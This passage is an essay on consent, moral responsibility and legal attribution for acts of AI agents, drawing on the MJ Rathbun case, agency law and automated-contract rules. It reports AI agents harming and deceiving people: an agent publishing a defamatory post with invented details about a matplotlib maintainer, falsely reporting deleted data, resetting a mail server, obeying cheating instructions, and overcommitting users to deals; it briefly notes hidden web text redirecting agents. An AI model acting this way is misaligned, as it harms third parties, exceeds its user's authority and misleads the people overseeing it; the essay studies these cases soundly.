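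A defender could add that the software's decisions are also part of the user's mind, although its planning met few of the conditions for that. Even if they were, that would not be enough to make them her consent. If she mumbles "yes" in her sleep, the word comes from her own brain and mouth, but nobody may act on it. The emails that AI agents gave to strangers raise a further problem. If whatever the software permits counts as the user's own permission, an outsider can get her consent with a cleverly worded message. The defender may correctly reply that tricking a person doesn't produce valid consent either, but then we still have to ask what she knew and decided, just as we would if the software were separate from her.

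*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues, more modestly, that when a user sends an AI agent to a service she is entitled to use, the entitlement remains hers and only the way she exercises it changes. This holds as long as the agent stays within what she authorised. The same reasoning can be applied to consent, but then her authorisation is what makes the consent hers.

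### Standing consent and how it ends

Bioethicists usually disapprove of letting a patient agree in advance to whatever her doctor thinks best, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They more readily accept some other broad permissions. Since 2018, for example, American rules have allowed people who give blood for a study to authorise its use in any future one. Waivers that a person can take back, such as "decide for me unless I ask to take over again", are also easier to accept.

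A standing instruction to an AI agent is most like a waiver of this kind, so it matters whether the user can take it back. She can cancel the instruction in a moment, but *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* points out that another AI agent further along may continue as if she still consented, and that companies may already have stored her data. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that one act of revocation should reach every AI agent working under the first agent's credentials. This would stop the software, but it wouldn't remove the allergy note from the restaurant's records. A user therefore gives up more when she grants a standing permission to share data than when she lets an AI agent accept dinner invitations, because she can still cancel a dinner.

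Consent can also go out of date without anyone withdrawing it. A user who let an app share her location with her partner may have forgotten the instruction by the time they separate. It would be unreasonable for him to say that she still agrees just because she never withdrew it. An expiry date or a reminder would help, though frequent reminders would defeat the purpose of a standing instruction.

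### Whether the other side should know

The people an AI agent writes to also make decisions, and may do so under a false impression. In medicine, lies and deliberately misleading silence can both invalidate consent. An AI agent that denies being software tells a lie, or at least sends one. An unsigned restaurant booking request is less clearly deceptive, because the staff have no particular reason to think a person typed it.

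Whether a user wrongs a recipient by not disclosing the agent seems to depend on what the recipient agreed to. Someone selling a used bicycle wants the money and probably doesn't care who wrote the messages. A friend who answers a kind note by describing her divorce has agreed to confide in a person, and she would have good reason to feel deceived if only software had read her reply. In *Patient experience and psychologists' attitudes toward AI in psychological treatment*, psychologists considered a digital twin that would talk to their clients between sessions. One stressed the need to be open about "when it is me and when it is my digital twin".

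An AI agent may send a message that its user knows nothing about. This differs from a secretary drafting a letter for someone else to sign, because the person who signs has normally seen the letter or at least told the secretary what to say.

Renzo's account explains why this matters when the message gives permission. Consent protects the recipient as well as the giver, because the recipient needs to know what he may do without wronging anyone. A photographer who receives a yes from a user's account may publish her portrait in good faith and later find out that she never agreed. If the message had been labeled as written by software, he could have asked her. But people might soon stop asking if every message carried that label, so it would be more useful to tell him whether she had approved this use of her portrait.

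## What the user is morally responsible for

Suppose the portrait that the photographer published also shows the user's brother, who had told his employer he was ill that day. He is in trouble because his sister's AI agent agreed to the photographer's request, and he can complain to her in several ways. If he says "You gave my picture away," he blames her for the act itself. If he says "How did this happen, and what will you do about it?", he asks her to answer for it, which a person may have to do without being at fault, as a hotel manager does when a guest's coat goes missing. If he says "You should never have let software reply to requests like that," he blames her for an earlier choice.

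The accusation that the user gave the picture away is weak unless the agent's act was her own. It is reasonable to ask her for an explanation whoever acted, because she set the agent up and can look at what it sent. Whether she was careless to let it reply depends on what she could have expected at the time.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

One could make all of these complaints about the February 2026 case in which an AI agent insulted Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a graph-drawing library with about 130 million downloads a month. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes a surge of poor contributions written with AI. In response, the project had begun requiring a human who understood the changes to vouch for any new code.

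An AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change that, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), offered a minor speed improvement in response to an issue labeled "Good first issue". Shambaugh closed the request as a matter of routine. The agent then looked up his past work and personal information and published a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The post attributed his decision to insecurity and prejudice, presented invented details as facts, and used his own contributions to make him look like a hypocrite. The agent later published an apology and continued submitting code to other projects.

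Shambaugh couldn't find out who was running the agent. It used OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers, so no company could switch it off. He asked whoever had started it to get in touch, anonymously if they liked, and added that he wasn't upset. At that stage he mainly wanted to know which model the agent ran on and what its instructions were.

The user, whom Shambaugh calls the operator, came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. He described the project as a social experiment. He had told the agent to blog often so that he could read about its work instead of getting messages. When it did message him about a comment, he usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". He wrote that he had not ordered the attack or read the post before it appeared.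 His statement also says "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the surrounding sentences suggest that he left out a "not". When the agent reported complaints, he told it only to act more professionally. He kept it running for six days after the attack.

Shambaugh also published the file that set the agent's personality. It contains the lines "Your a scientific programming God!" and "Don't stand down", along with a rule against being an asshole. The agent was free to edit this file, and the operator doesn't know when some of the combative lines were added.

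The operator's part in the post remains uncertain. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in, which Shambaugh considers good evidence that it was running by itself. He puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI. These are rough personal estimates, and nobody has been able to check the operator's statement. If the operator did order the attack, he is to blame for it much as if he had written it himself. His responsibility is harder to judge if the agent acted without direction, as Shambaugh thinks most likely.

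### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn would create a "responsibility gap". People hold an operator responsible for a machine because the operator knows roughly what it will do and can control it. When a machine changes its own rules through experience, neither its maker nor its operator may be able to predict its behaviour well enough for blame to be fair. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in 2007, using the example of an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The officer who sent it didn't order this, its programmers may have warned that it could make unexpected choices, and it makes no sense to punish the aircraft. Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons, because someone must be responsible for deaths in war.

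MJ Rathbun's operator could use the same argument, since he didn't predict the attack and the agent may have written some of its own instructions. The usual reply is to trace the fault to an earlier choice, as with the sleepwalker who didn't warn her host. This works only if the person could have expected something of the kind, though the operator didn't need to foresee a post about Shambaugh in particular. His agent was free to publish without asking him, and strangers would often reject its work, so it was fairly likely to offend somebody in public.

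But Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the personality file is. It contains no instruction to be malicious and none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. This counts somewhat in the operator's favour, because a reasonable person might have read the file and expected nothing worse than rudeness. Later operators will have less of an excuse because the case is now well known.

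Tracing also explains less about speech than about other harms. In Heinrichs, Beck and Friedrich's collection *Neuro-ProsthEthics*, Stephen Rainey discusses people who speak through a device connected to the nervous system. He argues that tracing can give a rough account of who is responsible for the effects of such speech, but not for its content. MJ Rathbun's operator may likewise be to blame for the damage to Shambaugh's reputation. But if he never believed that Shambaugh is prejudiced, it would be odd to ask him to defend that claim the way one could ask a columnist who had written it.

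The operator's responsibility for what he did after the attack doesn't have to be traced back to an earlier choice, because by then he knew that something had gone wrong. A comment from the agent's account defended him by arguing that a boss can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, while an operator can do little more than add a note to the instructions. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and advised against relying on it. The defence is weak in any case, because the operator could have stopped the agent, taken down the post or required the agent to show him drafts, all of which are easier than dismissing an employee.

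### Taking responsibility and sharing it

Some users will have done nothing careless, either before or after the act. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander doesn't feel, and people would think less of him if he dismissed the death as bad luck. A user whose AI agent has hurt someone might similarly accept that it is up to her to apologise and put things right, even if nobody could fairly blame her.

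Williams's driver did hit the child, whereas it is doubtful that the user did what her agent did. A closer comparison is the owner of a well-behaved dog that bites a visitor for the first time. She didn't bite anyone, but it would be strange if she felt no worse about it than her neighbours did. Similarly, a user can have good reason to take responsibility for an act that was not hers, and she can apologise for it without admitting that it was. Taking responsibility also requires more than a statement. MJ Rathbun's operator explained his setup, but because he stayed anonymous, Shambaugh could not hold him to anything.

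One weakness of relying on people to take responsibility is that they can refuse. Another reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that the provider should bear some of the responsibility. This is difficult with OpenClaw, because the operator switched between models from several companies, so none of them could see everything the agent was doing. With a product like a Dot, one company trains the model, runs it and decides when it has to ask, so it is much easier to say what the provider should have done differently. The provider's fault does not necessarily reduce the user's. If a carpenter fits a gate with a latch that doesn't hold and the farmer forgets to shut the gate, the farmer has been just as forgetful as he would have been with a good latch.

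Treating the user and the software as one extended mind doesn't clearly help. Marco Stier, another contributor to Heinrichs and colleagues' collection, argues that when doctors rely on software to make clinical decisions, a responsibility gap remains even if doctor and software form a single thinking system. He is pessimistic about closing it. Charles Rathkopf proposes judging people who use devices that turn brain signals into actions as we judge people who use any complicated tool. This is simpler, but it leaves open how well someone must understand a tool before she is at fault for its unexpected behavior.

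Users can also be blamed too readily. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system may similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even if that person had little control over what happened. A user who approves a harmful request after approving forty harmless ones that day is in this position. Others can blame her because she approved it, although the provider decided how many requests she would see and how much information each would contain. MJ Rathbun's operator is a poor example of a crumple zone because he had arranged not to be asked for approval.

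### Devices that make a person fit for blame

So far we have assumed that others can fairly blame the user if she is at fault. Telakivi and colleagues consider devices that can change whether this is true. They say a person is a moral agent, and so can bear moral responsibility, if she can choose freely, can work out what she ought to do in light of moral reasons, and is motivated and able to do it. Each of their imaginary users gains or loses one of these abilities.

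A device that improves someone's life can also expose them to criticism they would previously have escaped. Riku can't read other people's emotions, so he often fails to notice that he has upset someone. He wants to do better, and a helmet that interprets faces and voices lets him. Before he had the helmet, it would have been unfair to blame him for carrying on with a joke that was making a colleague miserable, but now it may be fair. Similarly, Mari has such severe difficulty controlling her impulses that she can't choose freely without a shirt that helps her, and Lisa, who has depression, knows what she should do but needs a device to give her the motivation to start.

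In other cases a device takes an ability away. Jari buys a memory enhancer that sometimes supplies vivid memories of things that never happened, and he begins to make moral decisions based on them. Sari leaves difficult moral choices to a device and gradually loses her motivation to do what is right. Reko, whose assistant came to run his daily life, no longer chooses freely. Telakivi and colleagues think it would be unfair to demand from these people what they can no longer do, but add that it matters whether they knew the risks when they took up the device, which is another use of tracing. Once Jari learns about the problem, it may not be enough for him to stop using the enhancer, since he might still have the false memories.

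The asymmetry that Telakivi and colleagues see in Reko's case also appears here. Riku's helmet seems to be part of him, while Jari's enhancer seems to get in his way. Whether a device supplies or suppresses a moral ability is a reasonable test of whether someone is fit for blame at all. It is less useful for deciding whose act a particular message was, because one device can do both. Riku's helmet might show him that a colleague is upset and then misread his sister's grief as boredom, and it would be strange if the helmet stopped being part of him while it misread her.

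The asymmetry also doesn't excuse MJ Rathbun's operator. Nothing suggests that the agent clouded his judgement or weakened his will. He wasn't paying attention, and he could have started at any time.

### How people cheat through machines

Not paying attention can be convenient for a user. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 Americans to report ten rolls of a die. Participants earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on, so they could earn more by lying. Some made the reports themselves, while others had to leave them to a simple program. Among those who used the program, the share who were honest depended heavily on how they instructed it.

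| How participants made or delegated their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results for those who did were very similar. Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, and a dial lets them get a dishonest result without explicitly asking for it.

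When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, only about a quarter asked for any cheating. In the die task, they asked for no more cheating from a machine than from a human, but the machines obeyed such requests more often. The researchers tested instructions to cheat as much as possible in the die task and in a task where people declared earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross. Human helpers followed roughly 25 to 40% of these instructions, although refusing cost them money. Four language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task. An explicit ban at the end of the user's message reduced the models' compliance most. Those models are now old, so the exact rates may be a poor guide to current products.

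These results weaken the excuse that a user never asked for the harmful part. Someone who turns a dial to "maximize profit" has a good idea of what she will get. But the results don't show that everyone who makes a vague request wants the harm that follows. The participants gained from the cheating, whereas Heyneman stood to gain very little from a promise he couldn't pay for. The results also suggest that a user who replaces a human assistant with software loses someone who might have refused.

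Delegation can also improve behaviour. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people cooperated more when they delegated to artificial agents in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. One plausible reason is that they had to commit to a plan in advance.

### Whom people blame

In other experiments, people judge a user from the outside. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), British and American participants read stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts, and rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, blame averaged 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the user had only told the system to make money and it chose hacking by itself, the user's score fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74.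 The scores hardly changed when the AI also chose the goal. Ratings of how far each party caused the loss followed a similar pattern.

However, participants blamed the AI less than they blamed a human for the same decision. In a version with the roles reversed, an AI told a human to make money and the human decided to hack the accounts. The human's blame averaged 94, compared with 74 for the AI.

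In another study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Where the user had asked only for money, the user's average blame dropped from 50 to 28, although the instruction was the same. Adding a developer who had skipped the safety tests also lowered the user's scores but left the AI's largely unchanged. Participants seem to have divided something like a fixed amount of blame, though nobody had told them to.

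The user doesn't seem any less responsible just because a story mentions more parts of the software. The drop is better evidence of how much descriptions can influence people, which matters if providers describe their own products. The scale also didn't separate blame for the hacking from blame for a careless instruction, so a score of 50 could mean participants thought the user half did the hacking, or didn't do it but should have been more careful. The causal ratings don't settle who acted either, since people can sensibly say that a storm caused a loss even though a storm doesn't act.

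Such studies are more informative if Cash is right that a community's practices help determine whose act something is, because we can learn from them how those practices are changing, though not whether they are fair.

Integrated AI agents learn about their users, and personalisation seems to affect praise more than blame. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore. The experiment described a blogger called Robin who publishes a post after skimming it. Robin had written the post by hand, with a standard language model, or with one trained on Robin's earlier writing. The post turned out to be either useful or full of harmful disinformation.

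For the useful post, participants outside China gave Robin 14 to 18 points more credit out of 100 with the personalised model than with the standard one. In Britain and the United States, Robin's credit with the personalised model was statistically indistinguishable from the credit for writing by hand. For the harmful post, the type of model made no significant difference to blame in three of the countries. One American participant said, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." Chinese participants blamed Robin about five points more for using the personalised model, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for factors such as experience with AI.

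This is nearly the reverse of the asymmetry that Telakivi and colleagues describe. With a standard model, Robin lost credit for the good post but kept the blame for the bad one. The two judgements are consistent if credit depends on skill and effort while blame can depend on carelessness alone. But Robin always pressed the button to publish, so the experiment doesn't show what people would think of a user whose AI agent had published the post while she slept.

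### When the software's acts feel like the user's own

Köbis and colleagues' work suggests that people behave worse when a machine puts some distance between them and the act. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous draft paper, proposes that closeness can be just as dangerous. It describes an investor whose trading software has learned from three years of her transactions. The trades resemble ones she would have made, so she comes to feel that they are hers. When the software begins to exploit less-informed traders, she sees the trades but takes them for her own good strategy and doesn't intervene. The draft calls this state "proxy agency", though it has little to do with the authorised proxies that Ludwig writes about.

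The hypothesis is plausible but untested. Its main support is laboratory work in which people felt more in control of an action when choosing it was easy. Those people were still acting for themselves, which is very different from having a program make trades overnight. The draft also cites a finding that YouTube's autoplay and recommendations make users feel less in control, and suggests that software has this effect when it overrides what users want. If the hypothesis is right, users of closely personalised software should be slow to stop it when it turns harmful, but the draft reports no experiment that checks this.

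*Is it Me?* (Zhang, Villa and El Ali, 2026) describes a prototype that could help test part of it. A user in virtual reality answers a moral question, and her avatar then continues in a copy of her voice, repeating her answer, improving it or arguing for the opposite conclusion. The researchers plan to ask users how far they feel like the author of what the avatar says. The system currently takes nearly 12 seconds to reply, and this delay may itself spoil the feeling.

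Feeling that an act is one's own wouldn't make it so. A gambler who blows on the dice may feel that he caused a six. But the feeling could still affect what a user is to blame for, because problems are harder to notice in something that seems familiar. The investor has a partial excuse for the first few trades, as does a man who has interrupted people all his life and doesn't notice himself doing it. Once another trader has complained to her, she has a reason to review the trades, even if they feel like her own.

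## How agency law and electronic contract rules attribute the act

Someone who bought shares from the investor's software wants to know whether he can hold her to the sale. Whether it felt like her own doing doesn't matter to him. His question is one of legal attribution, and lawyers had rules for answering it long before people could delegate sales to programs.

### How one person binds another

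In the United States, England and other common-law countries, the law of agency determines when one person's act binds another. The standard American summary is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and legal scholars. Courts often rely on the Restatement, although it is not legislation.

Suppose Nora asks her cousin Felix to sell her piano while she is abroad, and he agrees. Under the Restatement, Nora is a principal and Felix is her legal agent, because both have agreed that he will act on her behalf and under her control. If he bought the piano from her and resold it, he would be a dealer acting for himself. Nora doesn't have to control Felix closely. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the Restatement on this point, that "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands".

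Felix has actual authority to do whatever he reasonably believes Nora wants him to do, based on what she has said and done. This includes steps necessary or incidental to her goal. He can advertise the piano although she never mentioned advertising, but he can't include her violin in the sale to attract a buyer.

Apparent authority protects the buyer. Suppose Nora has told the buyer that Felix is handling the sale, but has privately told Felix to take no less than £2,000. If Felix accepts £1,500, he disobeys Nora, but the buyer can still hold her to the sale because her statement led him to reasonably believe that Felix could agree a price. If only Felix had claimed to have this power, the buyer's belief would not be enough.

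Nora can also ratify a sale that Felix had no authority to make, either by saying she accepts it or by keeping the money. She must know the important facts at the time, and she must adopt the whole bargain. She can't keep the £1,500 and refuse the free delivery Felix promised. If she rejects the sale and has done nothing to suggest that Felix had authority, the buyer can normally claim compensation from Felix for acting as if he did.

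Felix also owes Nora duties, mainly loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. He may not take a secret commission, and he must tell her if someone makes a higher offer. These duties are between the two cousins, so if Felix carelessly accepts a poor price that he had the power to accept, Nora may have a claim against him, but the buyer keeps the piano. The same is usually true if Felix is disloyal and the buyer has no way of knowing.

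### Software as an instrument

An AI agent cannot take Felix's place under these rules. Under comment e to section 1.04 of the Restatement, a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, and programs are "at present" instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user foresaw, the legal consequences for the user are the same as if any other instrument had malfunctioned.

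A legal agent must have legal capacity, which is the ability to hold rights and owe obligations. People and companies have it, but programs do not, so even a very capable program cannot be a legal agent. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous earlier version of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, adds that a program cannot make agreements, own property or lose a licence. A legislature could give programs legal capacity, and Kolt points out that the words "at present" leave room for a different rule.

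Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for drafting the Restatement, compared such software to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. Kolt thinks such comparisons are out of date because AI systems can now withhold information and deceive people. That is a good reason to doubt the comparison as an account of how the software works, but a weaker objection to the legal rule, which depends on who can owe money and would still apply to software that deceives people.

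The rule can leave a user worse off than she would be with a human helper. If Felix also sells the violin, Nora can argue that he had no authority to sell it. If she sets a program to sell her piano online and it also sells the violin, she can't argue this, because the program is an instrument and has no authority to exceed.

She may still have a defence in ordinary contract law. American courts can release someone from a contract she made by mistake if the mistake concerned a basic assumption and the other side had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A buyer who gets a fine old violin for £15 probably had reason to know of the mistake, but one who pays a normal price did not and will expect to receive the violin.

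### Rules written for automated contracts

In the 1990s, legislators started to write rules for software that makes contracts. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the American states, produced the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act in 1999, and nearly every state has enacted it. The Act calls a program that acts without a person's review an "electronic agent", but its official comments describe such a program as a tool.

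Section 9 of the Act attributes an electronic message or signature to a person if it was that person's act, which is nearly circular on its own. The comments explain that a person's acts include those of her electronic agent, and that the aim is to stop anyone from attributing a message to the machine. Under section 14, a program can form a contract with a person, and two programs can form one even if nobody knew what the programs were doing.

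Under Section 10, someone who means to order one lamp from a shop's website but types 11 can undo the order if the site gave her no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. She must tell the shop promptly, follow its reasonable instructions about returning the lamps, and not have benefited from them. This rule covers only errors that people make when dealing with someone else's software. If her own AI agent orders 11 lamps, she did not make the error, so she must rely on the general law of mistake.

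The drafters assumed that a program could act only within its preset programming. They noted in their comments that programs might become autonomous during the life of the Act and invited courts to interpret the definition accordingly. They did not say whether attribution should then have limits.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the electronic agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Other law determines when the action is attributable to that person.

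The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the most recent international text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in July 2024. It has legal force only where a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action according to any procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have agreed on none, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose.

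It isn't always obvious who that person is. UNCITRAL's guide to the law (2025) recommends looking for the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefits. The person need not know about the system's individual steps, and an unexpected outcome does not by itself prevent attribution. According to the guide, automated systems are tools with no will of their own. Article 7 links their output to a person and leaves the legal consequences to other rules. It does not affect any claim the user may have against the provider.

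During the drafting, someone suggested that a user's state of mind might be apparent from the system's design and the circumstances in which she put it into operation. A court could then have looked for her intentions partly in her software's settings, much as one would look there for her preferences under the extended mind argument. The drafters left out such a rule because countries' existing requirements vary so much, leaving judges to decide which facts matter.

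Article 8 is an optional rule for actions the user didn't expect. It prevents the other side from relying on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. Suppose a café owner's program orders 5,000 chairs for a room that seats forty. A supplier who has visited the café should realise that something is wrong. If the program orders sixty chairs, he may have no reason for suspicion, in which case the owner can't use Article 8 even if the order astonishes her. Some drafters thought the article was unnecessary and might interfere with existing law on mistakes, so each country can choose whether to adopt it.

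In May 2025 the European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes legislation, published model rules on consumers' use of what it calls digital assistants. These rules, too, are only a proposal. The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises several of them. A supplier must address conflicts of interest and warn users about trading partners the supplier knows to be problematic. Article 22 limits how far a consumer must accept an assistant's actions as her own when the assistant departs from what she could reasonably expect.

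At the webinar, the law professor Sophia Tang worried that this might be unfair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. Her concern seems justified where the trader had no warning. If a consumer's assistant orders six sofas instead of one, the shop that sent them is blameless, and the consumer may be too. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission thought that some of the obligations might be too rigid and discourage innovation. Neither objection shows that the consumer should pay for the sofas. The assistant's supplier could pay instead, although Tang feared that some of the rules already put too much liability on suppliers.

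The table compares the main rules. "Model Law" refers to the UNCITRAL text.

| Rule | Operative words or effect | When the software does something unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement, section 1.04, comment e (2006) | Programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" | The user is in the same position as with any other faulty instrument |
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, section 9 (1999) | A message is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person" | No special rule for errors by the user's own software; the law of mistake applies |
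| E-SIGN Act (2000) | A contract stands if the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound" | Left to other law |
| Model Law, Article 7 (2024) | Attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose" | Surprise alone does not prevent attribution |
| Model Law, Article 8 (2024, optional) | The other party "is not entitled to rely on that action" | Applies only if the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it |
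| European Law Institute model rules, Article 22 (2025, proposal) | Limits attribution to the consumer | Applies if the assistant departs from reasonable expectations |

Businesses can also settle some of this by agreement, which takes precedence over both Articles 7 and 8. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard clauses in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, which the Institute had not approved as of May 2026. Such clauses suit two companies whose systems trade every day, but they wouldn't help Heyneman, whose AI agent was writing to strangers.

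### Whether agency law suits AI agents

Kolt, who teaches law at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, accepts that AI agents are not currently legal agents, but he uses agency law to identify what can go wrong with them. In his main example, a user gives an AI agent $100,000 to invest and asks it to earn $1 million within months by selling things online. She doesn't say which platform it should use, what it may sell or how it may attract customers. A human agent would also have to interpret her wishes, and agency law has developed rules for that over a long time.

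The user may also not know beforehand whether the AI agent can run a shop well, and afterwards she may be unable to tell whether it made its profit honestly. It may serve someone else's interests, for instance if the provider uses her business records to train new models. It may also pass work on to other AI agents. A human legal agent can normally appoint a subagent only if the principal agrees, or in an emergency when the principal can't be reached.

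Kolt doubts that the usual remedies will work, since a commission that motivates a salesman to find a good price would not motivate software. He also argues that AI agents often fail through incompetence, whereas agency law mainly addresses disloyalty. Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, notes that a program could be designed to maximize its own earnings, but it would then have the conflict of interest that agency law was meant to control.

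Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat agency law as a specification of harms to avoid, and look to software engineering for ways to avoid them. Penalties may keep a human from exceeding his authority, but a program can lack the means to exceed its own. Much software deals with other software through an API, an interface that accepts only certain requests. If a bank's API rejects payments above $500, an AI agent can't make a larger one through it, however it interprets its instructions.

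Such a limit would not have stopped the promise at Davos, because an email system can't easily distinguish a polite request for a meeting from an offer of 24,000 francs. Desai and Riedl also rely on value alignment, which means training AI systems to behave as people want, but they find that computer science has so far left out the duties to be loyal and to avoid conflicts of interest. They want developers to train systems to follow these duties too.

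They also consider the third party, since agency usually involves three parties. In one case they cite, the head of a company used AI for customer service and honoured the wrong prices it quoted. If a human employee had quoted them, a lawyer might call his decision ratification, or might say that the customers could already hold the company to prices that came from its own service desk.

Cheong and colleagues think the analogy fails earlier, because nobody can say who the principal and the agent are. One company may train the model, another run it and a third build a product around it, all before the user types anything. Outsiders can also redirect an AI agent by hiding text on a web page. A buyer might bribe Felix, but couldn't redirect him by hiding a sentence in a letter.

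*Agents Aren't Agents* uses everyday examples to show the difficulty. A customer who books through an airline's own AI agent is at most a third party, because the software works for the airline. If an author hires a literary agency that uses AI to pitch manuscripts, the agency is her legal agent. When someone lets the coding program Cursor update his blog, the paper finds no agency, because the program acts under his name rather than its own. That reason is doubtful, since a press officer who posts under a politician's name can still be the politician's legal agent. The stronger reason is that Cursor has no legal capacity.

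Cheong and colleagues also examine each duty in turn. They cite tests in which most of the 23 language models tested recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Another study they cite describes an AI agent that said it had deleted some names when it could still see them, and one that reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. In coding work, the computation the same model used on the same task varied by a factor of up to thirty, so a user can't get the kind of estimate a builder would give.

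One reply is that many parties influence human agents too. An estate agent may have trained at a college, work to her firm's sales targets and follow a licensing board's rules. Cheong and colleagues grant that human agency often involves organisations and intermediaries, but point out that the law can still divide it into pairs of principal and agent. Perhaps the law could do the same for software by treating the provider as the user's legal agent. *Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that this is the only plausible arrangement for the literary agency in its example, which would then be responsible for everything its software did.

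Unlike a literary agency, which has agreed to represent its authors, a company that sells access to an AI agent may have agreed only to supply a service, and its terms may deny that it acts for anyone. Under the Restatement, what the parties call their relationship doesn't determine whether the company is the user's agent, but the company must in some way have agreed to act on her behalf and under her control. Even if it has, *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that the company can use its terms of service to narrow its duties. Some professions have duties that a contract can't remove, but no such duties cover most of the work that AI agents do, such as managing email.

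More importantly, the duties matter less to people outside the relationship. Felix can bind Nora by accepting a careless price, so an AI agent's carelessness doesn't by itself show that its user isn't bound by the deal. The evidence that Cheong and colleagues collect is a strong reason not to trust an AI agent as one would trust a lawyer, but it has much less bearing on whether a hotel can rely on the booking the AI agent made.

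Other scholars have argued for treating AI agents as legal agents. Matthew Scherer observes that agency law already allows for agents who are intelligent, use discretion and sometimes go against their instructions. Samir Chopra and Laurence White suggest that the case for applying agency law grows stronger as software becomes more autonomous. Simon Chesterman disagrees, because a principal is not liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority. Agency law would therefore release the user just when her software had got out of control, and leave the third party with a claim against a program that has no money.

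Chesterman's objection is serious, but apparent authority limits its force. A user who gives an AI agent her email account and lets it negotiate for months has given other people some reason to believe that it can make agreements for her. They could hold her to the kind of agreement they had come to expect, even one she had privately forbidden. The objection remains strong where she has done nothing to lead a stranger to believe the agent has that authority.

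The European Law Institute's rules treat digital assistants as tools, but Tang doubted that this departed from agency theory, because the rules had several agent-like features. Her doubt seems well founded, since a rule that excuses a consumer when a digital assistant goes beyond reasonable expectations has much of the same effect as a limit on an agent's authority. Legislators can adopt such a limit without deciding that software is anyone's agent.

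### Whether Heyneman would owe 24,000 francs

The reported facts of the Davos case don't include the emails, and a court would first have to decide whether Swiss or some other law governed them. The various rules still show which facts the court would have to establish.

If a human assistant had made the same deal, her actual authority would depend on what she could reasonably believe Heyneman wanted. Even if his request was broad enough to include sponsorship, it hardly suggested that she could spend 24,000 francs without asking him, so she probably lacked actual authority.

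The Swiss businessman would then have to show apparent authority. His case would be stronger if Heyneman had introduced the assistant as the person arranging his participation, or had honoured similar deals before. If the businessman knew the assistant only from her own messages, her assurance that she could agree to a sponsorship would not be enough.

Heyneman also doesn't seem to have ratified the deal. He said that he couldn't pay, which is close to rejecting it. His later payment of nearly 4,000 euros looks more like a new and much smaller bargain, since he could not ratify only about a sixth of a sponsorship. The answer would be different if he had learned the terms and then appeared on stage as a sponsor. So if a human assistant had made the deal, he would probably not owe the money, and the businessman might have a claim against the assistant.

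Under the instrument rule, the software's lack of authority is no defence. A court would treat the emails as Heyneman's own and ask whether a reasonable recipient would have read them as accepting the sponsorship. If so, he has a contract unless he has another defence, such as mistake. Being asleep at the time would not help him. His strongest evidence would be that the businessman had reason to know of the mistake, perhaps from an earlier email saying that Heyneman was looking for a free place.

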